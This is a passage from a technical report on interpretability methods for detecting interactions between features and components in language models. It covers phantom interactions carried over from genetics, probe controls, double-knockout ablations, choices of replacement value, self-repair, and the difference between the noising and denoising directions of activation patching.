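Hemani's group replied that this couldn't explain pairs on different chromosomes, where variants are not usually correlated. Their own later work undermined that reply. In *Retraction Note*, Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) explain that the test they had used can produce too many false positives when a marker imperfectly represents a nearby variant with a large additive effect. All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, and all but Greg Gibson agreed to retract the paper.

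de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out when such phantoms arise. Their model has one causal variant with a purely additive effect and two markers with no effect. A phantom requires all three to be correlated, but imperfectly. If a sum of the two markers predicts the causal variant exactly, nothing remains for the product term to explain.

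They then simulated traits using real genotypes from up to 250,000 people. At a significance level of 0.05, a test should find an interaction in 5% of cases where none exists. When the causal variant explained 1% of the trait's variance and the squared correlation between the markers was about 0.1, the false positive rate was 28% with 250,000 people and not much above 5% with 10,000.

More data makes the problem worse because the phantom coefficient is nonzero in the population regression. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it, so a test is more likely to reject the hypothesis that it is zero. Recordings from a language model can easily cover hundreds of millions of tokens, enough to make even a tiny phantom coefficient statistically significant.

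Some geneticists tried to avoid phantoms by testing only pairs with a squared correlation below 0.1. De los Campos and colleagues found this limit too lenient, while a limit of 0.01 brought the error rate close to 5% in their simulations. Even the stricter limit may not be safe for text. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, point out that three variants can depend on each other in a way that can't be detected from any pair. Suppose A, B and C each occur in half of the inputs, and C is present if and only if exactly one of A and B is. Every pair is then uncorrelated, but an output that depends only on C gives a phantom interaction between A and B of −2 times C's effect.

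Misztal and colleagues note that phantom terms can improve predictions because they capture part of a missing cause. Better accuracy on held-out data therefore doesn't show that a product term reflects the mechanism.

In *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) use ancestry to study how an unmeasured variant can produce a false interaction between two measured variants, A and B. A variant that arose once should occur in a group of people who inherited it from a common ancestor. The paper shows that a false interaction can arise if the unmeasured variant marks the people with both A and B, only A, only B, or neither. For example, the people with both are those with A minus those with only A, so an unmeasured variant that marks the A-only group can produce the same false interaction as one that marks the people with both.

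Ignatieva and Ferreira's method searches reconstructed family trees for groups that could carry a variant responsible for an apparent interaction, and calculates how large the variant's effect would have to be to explain it. A large required effect makes a phantom interaction less likely. For 12 of the pairs from the 2014 paper, one version of the test gave minimum effects of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations of the trait. This doesn't prove that the interactions are false. Ignatieva and Ferreira stress that when a suitable group exists, the data can't distinguish an interaction from an additive effect.

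A similar calculation is possible for a language model. In the formula for the phantom contrast, the part in brackets can't exceed 2 in absolute value, so a single hidden feature needs an effect of at least 0.4 to explain an interaction of 0.8. Several hidden features with smaller effects could also produce it together. Unlike in a genotyping study, the full activations are available, so a researcher can search them for C. An SAE's dictionary may omit C, just as a marker study omits most of the genome.

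### Combinations too rare to observe

Regressions and probes also miss real interactions when the two features rarely occur together. If each feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, independently of the other, both fire on about one token in a million. A sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no such token.

The rarest combination limits the precision of the contrast. Suppose the logit difference varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2. With one joint occurrence, the standard error of I is about 2, regardless of how many examples the other combinations have. Reducing it to 0.2 requires about 100 joint occurrences, or about 100 million tokens. Training a probe to recognise the combination is difficult for the same reason, because one example isn't enough.

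Related features often occur together more than chance would predict. If chance alone would produce one co-occurrence per million tokens, a pair that occurs together 100 times as often produces about 100. But whatever makes the features co-occur, such as a topic, a source or a stock phrase, may also affect the output directly. The pairs with enough data for a regression are therefore often the ones most likely to show spurious interactions.

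Counting by message instead of by token can also help, since attention lets a feature at one position interact with a feature at another. If a feature fires at random on 0.1% of tokens, it appears somewhere in 39% of 500-token messages. Real features cluster, so the actual figure would be lower.

The surest remedy is to write inputs that contain both features. Negative examples need as much care. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1. Over half of its activity came from other text, mostly section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score.

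### Controls

Shuffling the weights tests whether a probe's success depends on what the model has learned. If an XOR probe works equally well on the shuffled model, the combination comes from the inputs and the architecture. If it fails, the researcher should check that probes can still read A and B, because a shuffled model that has lost either feature can't preserve their XOR. Failure shows that training mattered, but not that the trained model uses the combination.

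Control labels test how much the probe can learn on its own. In the city experiment, a researcher could give each city a random label, 0 or 1, and train the same probe to predict it. The label stays the same wherever the city appears, so a probe can learn it by memorising words. If the probe does as well on this label as on XOR, its success on XOR is weak evidence. Each statement and its negation should also go in the same set, either training or test.

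Changing how often the features occur helps with regressions only if it also changes how the features relate to possible hidden causes. Suppose a researcher doubles the share of messages that mention weapons but draws each of the four feature combinations from the same archive as before. The average output for each combination stays the same, and so does any phantom interaction. Using messages from a different source, without the police header, would break the link between the features and the hidden cause. If the interaction I then disappears, the hidden cause C is a likely explanation, although a real interaction can also change with the background.

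An intervention gives a more direct answer. The simplest is to edit the text of each message into four versions, with and without the weapon and with and without the intent, and change nothing else. The header is then the same in all four, so it can't create a contrast between them.

To find out whether the model uses an XOR direction that a probe has found, an experimenter can remove that direction from the activations and see whether the output's contrast for A and B changes. Removing almost any direction may shift the output, so a shift alone isn't enough evidence. The experimenter can compare the result with the effect of removing random directions of similar size, and should check that the model still gives sensible answers.

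The probe's training method affects this test. In experiments that included a toy transformer, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares could predict the target variable but failed when used for interventions, even with exhaustive data. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions that mostly worked in interventions. The paper recommends trying several penalty strengths and choosing the one that works best in interventions rather than the most accurate one.

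Interventions can also be inconclusive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) pushed a model's activations along the direction that changed a probe's predicted answer fastest. The experiment failed a preset check, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information the probe decoded.

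## Testing by ablating two components together

A double knockout removes each of two components from a model separately, then removes both, and compares the damage. The experimenter chooses which components to remove in each run, so the test avoids the hidden causes that confound regressions. The result still depends on what replaces the removed activations and on how close the damage brings the model to breaking down.

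### The procedure

1. Choose the output scale, the prompts, and the values that will replace A's and B's activations.
2. Run the model on each prompt four times: intact, without A, without B, and without both.
3. Calculate the damage from each removal, as the fall in the logit difference or the rise in the loss.
4. Subtract the two single damages from the joint damage to get the damage contrast.
5. Average the contrast over prompts and calculate a confidence interval.
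6. Repeat the test on random pairs that resemble A and B.

The interval should reflect how much the contrast varies between prompts. The bootstrap, a common method, draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to use the same prompts for all four runs, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) used 5,000 such draws, resampling the intact and damaged runs together.

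Random pairs show how large a contrast arises between unrelated components. Their components should come from the same layers as A and B and do similar damage on their own. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) matched its controls this way when looking for heads that matter more once three particular heads are removed. It chose the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the real three in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Removing the real three picked out eight known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The matched sets scored 0.40, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the result.

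### Two rows that fail together

Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a double knockout on DNABERT-2, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Their components were rows of the weight matrix that produces an MLP's output. Each row computes one of the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, and setting the row to zero removes that number at every position. They measured the loss on 256 stretches of the human genome, hiding the same 15% of tokens in every run. Two rows in layer 9 gave these results:

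| Rows removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| r264 | 0.0218 |
| r294 | 0.0064 |
| Both | 2.0400 |

The damage contrast is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118. Removing both rows divides the typical probability of the right token by about 7.7. Removing r264 alone lowers it by about 2%, and removing r294 alone by less than 1%.

A positive damage contrast is consistent with two rows that can each make up for the loss of the other. Both rows belong to the same MLP, so neither receives the other's output as input, and the interaction must arise in a later step.

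The contrast fell to 0.0528 when Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the rows instead of deleting them. In a smooth system, halving both changes should cut a pairwise interaction to about a quarter, or 0.50 here. The measured value is about a tenth of that, so most of the interaction appears only when the rows are nearly gone. Perhaps half of either row is enough for the task. Alternatively, full removal may cause a general breakdown in the model, and the researchers warn that full ablation can do this. The half-strength contrast is still positive, which suggests that the breakdown doesn't create the whole interaction.

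### Predicting new ablations

A single pair could be a chance finding, so Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested whether pairwise terms improve predictions. They took ten rows with unusually large activations, including r264 and r294, and measured the damage from ablating 118 combinations of two or more of them. They fitted two models to 78 combinations, used 20 for tuning, and predicted the remaining 20. One model summed a fitted effect for each row. The other also included a term for each of the 45 pairs.

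| Share of variance explained in the 20 held-out combinations | Half strength | Full removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted separate effects | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Separate effects and pairs | 0.888 | 0.790 |

Pairwise terms reduced the average error by 55% at half strength and 24% at full removal, and they reduced it at both strengths in all 100 alternative splits of the data. The largest of the 45 pairwise terms was for r264 and r294, even though the fitting data didn't include their direct double knockout.

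This is good evidence that the damages don't simply add up in the loss, but weaker evidence that particular pairs of rows interact. As in global epistasis, the rows' effects might add on a hidden scale and then pass through one curve, which pairwise terms would help approximate. None of the models compared included such a curve. Neither row reverses the other's effect, so a suitable rescaling of the loss could, in principle, remove their interaction.

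### A removal that undoes damage

In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, the same study found a sign interaction, which no strictly increasing rescaling of the loss can remove. Deleting row r161 in layer 7 raised the loss by 287.2%, and deleting r749 raised it by 2.2%. Deleting both raised it by only 2.1%. A third row in the layer, r227, raised the loss by 698.9% alone. The table gives each damage as a percentage of the intact model's loss:

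| Rows removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Damage contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| r161 and r749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |
| r161 and r227 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| r227 and r749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |

Removing r749 slightly raises the loss of the intact model, but it almost completely repairs a model that lacks r161.

The contrast between r161 and r749 is negative, as it would be under AND, but the four outputs show a different pattern. Under AND, removing either part would do the full damage, whereas here only removing r161 while leaving r749 in place does. One possible explanation is that r749 does harm unless r161 offsets it. The two rows point in more similar directions than any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which they cancel because they point in opposite directions. Tzanakakis and colleagues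 don't propose a mechanism.

A programming error could have produced the same numbers. If the script had put r161 back before the joint run, only r749 would have been missing and the loss would have risen by 2.2%, almost exactly what they measured. They therefore wrote a second, independent implementation that restored the rows from separate copies and remeasured the intact loss after every restoration. Every damage measurement matched the original, the order of removal made no difference, and the restored model's loss agreed with the intact loss to ten significant figures.

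### What replaces the removed activation

These experiments replaced the rows' outputs with zeros. Researchers have used several other replacements:

| Replacement | Value written over the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs |
| Resampled | Its value on another input, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information |
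| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average |

The optimal constant comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Li and Janson distinguish the harm a replacement does by deleting information about the input from the harm it may do by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a resampled value may make later layers compute as if the sentence contained a different name.

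Li and Janson found the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested it on a task where the language model GPT-2 small fills in a name. For the median attention head or MLP, replacement with this constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zeros, 33% as much as with means, and 18% as much as with resampled values. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, so they attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

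Optimal ablation became one option among several. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, included it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used it to test whether circuits, small sets of components meant to explain a behaviour, reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Optimal ablation improved the agreement between some circuits and the model, but large gaps remained on the name task.

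In a double knockout, the joint run should use the same constants as the single runs. If an experimenter trains new constants for the pair, the joint damage can only fall, at least on the training data and with the same measure of damage. The damage contrast falls with it, which can hide a backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that experimenters who replace a component's activation with a zero, mean or resampled value don't control how much of its signal they remove. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite truth value. On their scale, +1 is a component's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and −1 is its activation on the partner statement.

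Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so each lies 0.5 from the midpoint of 2.5. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. In both cases, this makes the neuron look like very strong evidence for "false" instead of removing its evidence. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs whose activations barely differ.

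### When zeros and resampled values disagree

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In one task, the language model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the logit difference between the answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons were almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted by more than the study's threshold.

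Yavuz found that replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, or with their mean over other questions, had almost no effect. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 but differed from their average by only 0.12, so resampling left them nearly unchanged. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on, but the experiment gave no evidence that this signal carried information about the particular question.

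Either replacement can be appropriate. Setting the neurons to zero tests whether the model depends on them at all, while resampling their values tests whether it depends on how they vary between questions. But resampling hardly changes these neurons, so a double knockout with resampled values would give a contrast near zero however they are connected. A zero contrast is informative only if at least one of the removals changes the activations enough to matter.

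The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared counterfactual, mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that all three supported the same division of neurons by subject area. With mean ablation, removing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in that domain and by 0.6 points in others. Broad differences between large groups of neurons like these may be less sensitive to the replacement than the contrast for one pair.

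### Disjoint groups that each change the answer

Yavuz's second task used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values on the first step alone. This made the models favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

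| Model | Variance explained by adding single effects | Interacting pairs | Cases where disjoint subsets each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 4 of 726 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 7 of 726 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84% | 11 of 660 | 7 of 8 |

Additive effects and a threshold are enough to explain the last column, though it may look like evidence of backup. Suppose the logit difference is 3, and replacing either of two separate groups lowers it by 4. Replacing one group gives −1, and replacing both gives −5. The contrast is zero in logits, yet replacing either group alone flips the answer. In terms of accuracy this is an AND, because the right answer requires both groups to keep their normal activations. If the groups were true backups, replacing one would leave the answer intact.

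The results vary with the models' confidence in a way that fits this explanation. Disjoint subsets each flipped the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the intact model's logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split means little.

The low count of interacting pairs may also miss some interactions. A pair counted only if its contrast was at least three times the rounding noise. That noise reached 0.5 logits in one model, so an interaction of just under 1.5 logits could go uncounted there. Ablating a subset of neurons together caused, on average, about 80% of the summed damage from ablating each one alone. Small negative contrasts across many of the 66 pairs in a group could produce this shortfall even if few pass the threshold.

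### The single-cell model

The shortfall is larger in Geneformer, a transformer for data on gene activity in single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed SAE features and measured the change in features of a later layer. In Kendiukhov's earlier study of 20 pairs, the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the single effects, with a median of 74% of that sum. For eight triplets of features, the figure was about 59%. Of 5,000 measurements of the triplets' effects on later features, 94.1% fell short of the sum and only 0.14% exceeded it.

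Kendiukhov calls this redundancy because removing a second feature adds little damage once the first is gone. Under this report's sign convention, however, the damage contrast is negative, whereas backups give a positive one. A negative contrast is consistent with features that act through a shared path, or with an effect that levels off as damage accumulates.

The choice of effect measure could also produce figures like these. In another experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov used Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a measure of spread. If the ratios use d and the spread is that of the changes themselves, the joint effect of perfectly additive features can be smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Suppose two features have equal effects and their changes vary independently between measurements. Removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the spread by √2,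 so the joint d is 1/√2, or 71%, of the sum of the individual d values. For three such features, it is 1/√3, or 58%.

These values are close to the reported 74% and 59%. The one triplet that mixed two biological pathways had a ratio of 56%, slightly below the average for triplets from one pathway, although features from different pathways should overlap less. Neither observation shows that Geneformer's features are additive. Comparing the average changes without dividing by their spread would show whether the measure is responsible.

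### Self-repair and components in series

Around 2022 and 2023, researchers noticed that later parts of a language model can compensate when an earlier part is missing, which they called self-repair. Examples include the backup heads that fill in names and the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for the loss of an attention layer. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of self-repair to layer normalization and part to neurons that normally work against an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

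Self-repair makes a single ablation understate a component's importance. It also makes double knockouts harder to interpret when one component feeds another. Suppose component C adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later component R reads C's signal and subtracts 1. If R instead relayed C's signal, it would add 1.

| | R opposes C | R relays C |
|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 3 | 5 |
| Damage, C removed | 3 | 5 |
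| Damage, R removed | −1 | 1 |
| Damage, both removed | 3 | 5 |
| Damage contrast | +1 | −1 |

The contrast here isn't zero even though every step is linear, because removing C also changes what R computes. An opposing component therefore looks like a backup, and a relay looks like part of an AND. To check for this, an experimenter can hold R at its intact value while removing C. In the first column, the damage from removing C then rises from 3 to 4, and the contrast becomes zero. The DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 rows don't have this problem because each pair lies within a single MLP.

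Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair often works like the first column. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the judgement that a statement was true or false. They moved those neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value on the partner statement. The contributions of most later components changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat at first and then rise.

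Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three signal levels explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two intermediate levels, depending on the model. Other smooth curves might fit equally well, and the evidence comes mainly from one task. But varying the signal gradually can distinguish a component that acts like a switch from one that opposes the main neurons steadily, which ablating two components together at a single strength can't do.

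Gong and colleagues instead studied self-repair by removing a chosen set of components and looking for others that then became important. To test whether the components they found did the repair, they removed the three main heads and held the top eight heads they had found at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Layer normalization didn't explain the compensation, since the known backups kept about 80% of their added importance when the researchers fixed its divisors at their intact values. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

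*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that some of the evidence for self-repair can arise without any repair. It describes models where deleting any one carrier of a signal leaves the decision unchanged, but replacing that carrier with its value from an opposite input flips the decision. For example, suppose a decision is positive when the sum of two carriers is greater than 0.5, and each carrier is worth 1. Deleting one carrier lowers the sum to 1, so the decision stays positive. Replacing it with −1 lowers the sum to 0, so the decision flips. The results differ because replacement changes the sum by twice as much as deletion, not because the other carrier compensates for the deletion.

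### Activations that the model never produces

Ablating two components together usually moves a model further from its normal state than ablating either one alone. If a later neuron responds only to inputs outside the normal range, the joint ablation may activate it when neither single ablation does. The test then detects an interaction that is real in the ablated model but plays no part in ordinary use.

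*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside a model's natural distribution. This divergence can be harmless, if later layers ignore it, or "pernicious", if it changes which mechanism produces the output. Researchers needed a way to tell these cases apart.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway was inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, and by switching the pathways off they could see exactly which interventions depended on them.

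An intervention can be misleading even when the altered activation lies close to normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 (0.5 is chance) at identifying interventions that got the expected answer through a planted pathway. These misleading interventions were often closer to normal activations than the valid ones were.

A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Unusual combinations are a particular concern for double knockouts, because two replacement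 values can each be normal but never occur together.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention on a grammar task. These were single interventions meant to change an answer, so the rates may differ for joint ablations.

An experimenter can adapt the range check to a double knockout by repeating all four runs with later neurons limited to their normal ranges. If the contrast disappears, it depended on activity outside those ranges. It may still reflect a real backup, since a backup may also work outside its normal range once the main component is removed. Repeating the test at half strength and with a second replacement value helps distinguish a real backup from an artifact of the ablation.

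Unrelated components can also show a negative contrast, without any unusual pathway, if the logit difference reaches its practical floor. If so, matched random pairs will show a similar contrast. Repeating the test at half strength also helps, because the output may then stay above the floor.

### Interactions that the test misses

A double knockout can't detect a backup if a third component can perform the same function. In the earlier example of three interchangeable heads, every pair has a contrast of zero, and all the damage from removing the three heads appears in the three-way term. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the damage from removing any set of components is exactly the sum of the damages from removing each one alone and the interaction terms among them.

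Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each component in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of other components. The change in the effect is the sum of every interaction that links the component to the set, so they don't have to calculate each term separately. In GPT-2 small, testing the other 141 heads against a set of three takes 284 evaluations. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum, and the method can't show which member of the set is responsible for a change.

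The second kind of miss occurs when a pair is never selected for testing. For example, pairing only components that do noticeable damage when ablated alone would exclude r264 and r294 in DNABERT-2, which each do tiny damage alone. Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. No score based on those measurements can then tell them apart, which limits any method for choosing pairs.

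Yavuz's groups have this weakness too. Half of the 12 neurons had the strongest measured effects and the other half had the next strongest estimated effects, so the study may have left out neurons that act only in combination. The SmolLM2 interaction was also easy to miss. Tzanakakis and colleagues first tested one row in each of 22 models, and those rows included r227 but not r161. They found r161 only after deleting 36 rows of the same layer one at a time, and found its interaction with r749 only after deleting rows in pairs.

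## Testing with activation patching

Activation patching can test whether a single component interacts with the rest of the model, whereas a double knockout tests whether two chosen components interact. The experimenter chooses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a counterfactual prompt that changes something relevant to that behaviour. In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt, but one component's activation is replaced with its activation from the counterfactual prompt. In denoising, the model runs on the counterfactual prompt, and the component's activation is replaced with its clean activation. In both cases, the model recomputes the later layers. Noising is the same as ablation with a counterfactual replacement value.

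Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the output requires two components, as under AND, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still in its counterfactual state. Under OR, either component is enough to produce the behaviour, so denoising them one at a time identifies both, while noising them one at a time identifies neither.

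Denoising a late component can also restore the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but denoising only the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt.

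### Why the two directions disagree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the difference between the two directions is an interaction contrast. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the counterfactual prompt and M the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model runs on a but M has its activation from a′. The four outputs fill the usual table:

| | Everything else from a′ | Everything else from a |
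|---|---|---|
| **M from a′** | Y(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| **M from a** | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a) |

The two directions measure M's effect in different columns:

Denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting the first from the second gives

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is the interaction contrast I, where one "feature" is M being in its clean state and the other is everything else being in its clean state. So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus INT. Causal-inference researchers call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE).

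"Everything else" means whatever bypasses M. For an attention head, this is the residual stream entering its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Later components are not part of the bypass because they respond to both M and the bypass. The residual stream carries information past every layer, so every head and MLP in a transformer has a bypass.

### How large the difference can be

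Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where M writes to it, into the output. Switching M from its counterfactual to its clean activation adds a vector δ_M to the stream, and switching the bypass adds a vector δ_B. If z is the stream on the counterfactual prompt, then

INT = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z)

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The effect of adding δ_M depends on the slope of Ψ in that direction. INT is the change in this effect once δ_B is also present, so it depends on how the slope changes, which is a second derivative. Integrating along both sides of the parallelogram gives

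INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

For example, suppose the stream is a single number z and Ψ(z) = z², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. If z = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2, then INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which is the product of δ_M, δ_B and the second derivative (1 × 2 × 2).

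INT is zero if either M or the bypass has the same activation on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of switching M and switching the bypass are additive, as they are when Ψ is linear over the parallelogram.

To test the role of distance, the same study gradually moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to counterfactual values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This follows from the formula if the average curvature stays about the same along the way, but it doesn't follow from an upper bound.

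### One attention head measured in both directions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

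Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that John's name has already appeared, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to reduce later heads' attention to John. Name movers then copy the remaining name to the output, while negative name movers oppose this copying. The circuit also includes eight supposed backup name movers.

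Their counterfactual prompts replace the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie", and leave the rest unchanged. No name repeats, and neither Mary nor John appears.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured every head in both directions on 1,000 such pairs of prompts. L9H9, a name mover in layer 9, had the largest denoising effect. Giving it its clean activation in the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing its activation in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect in that direction. INT is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is almost 90% smaller when everything else is clean.

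Denoising another name mover, L9H6, raises the logit difference by 1.085, but noising it also raises the logit difference, by 0.473. Noising alone would suggest that L9H6 is one of the most harmful heads in the model. Wang and colleagues found that corrupting L9H6 causes a large drop in the logit difference under path patching, which lets a changed activation reach the output without passing through other heads. Self-repair probably explains the discrepancy, since ordinary noising lets later heads respond to the corruption.

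### Heads that each direction misses

The table gives average effects for eight heads, with ranks among all 144:

| Head | Role | Denoising | INT | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
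| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | +0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising ranks heads that copy names too low. Four of the supposed backup heads behave much like name movers and rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

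Noising ranks all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit, but denoising ranks only one of them, L5H5, that high. The counterfactual prompt probably explains the difference. A clean duplicate-token head can signal which position to avoid, but the names in the counterfactual prompt are Alice, Bob and Charlie, so avoiding one of them does not favour Mary over John.

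*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also found heads in this task, such as L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, that have almost no effect when patched alone but contribute in pairs. However, L4H11 ranks seventh by noising in the table above, perhaps because that study replaced activations with means instead of values from a matched prompt.

### How the counterfactual prompt changes the answer

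A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country. This reveals components that identify the person, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country.

In the names task, swapping Mary and John throughout the sentence changes the right answer but not its position, so the outputs of the heads that signal position change little. When noising uses this counterfactual, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the counterfactual uses three new names instead.

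The counterfactual also affects how well the two directions agree. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compared their rankings of all attention heads using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
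| Names | Two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

This pattern fits the bound, since similar prompts give small δ_M and δ_B. An earlier study of gender bias that swapped a single pronoun found nearly equal effects in both directions, and its framework assumed no interaction.

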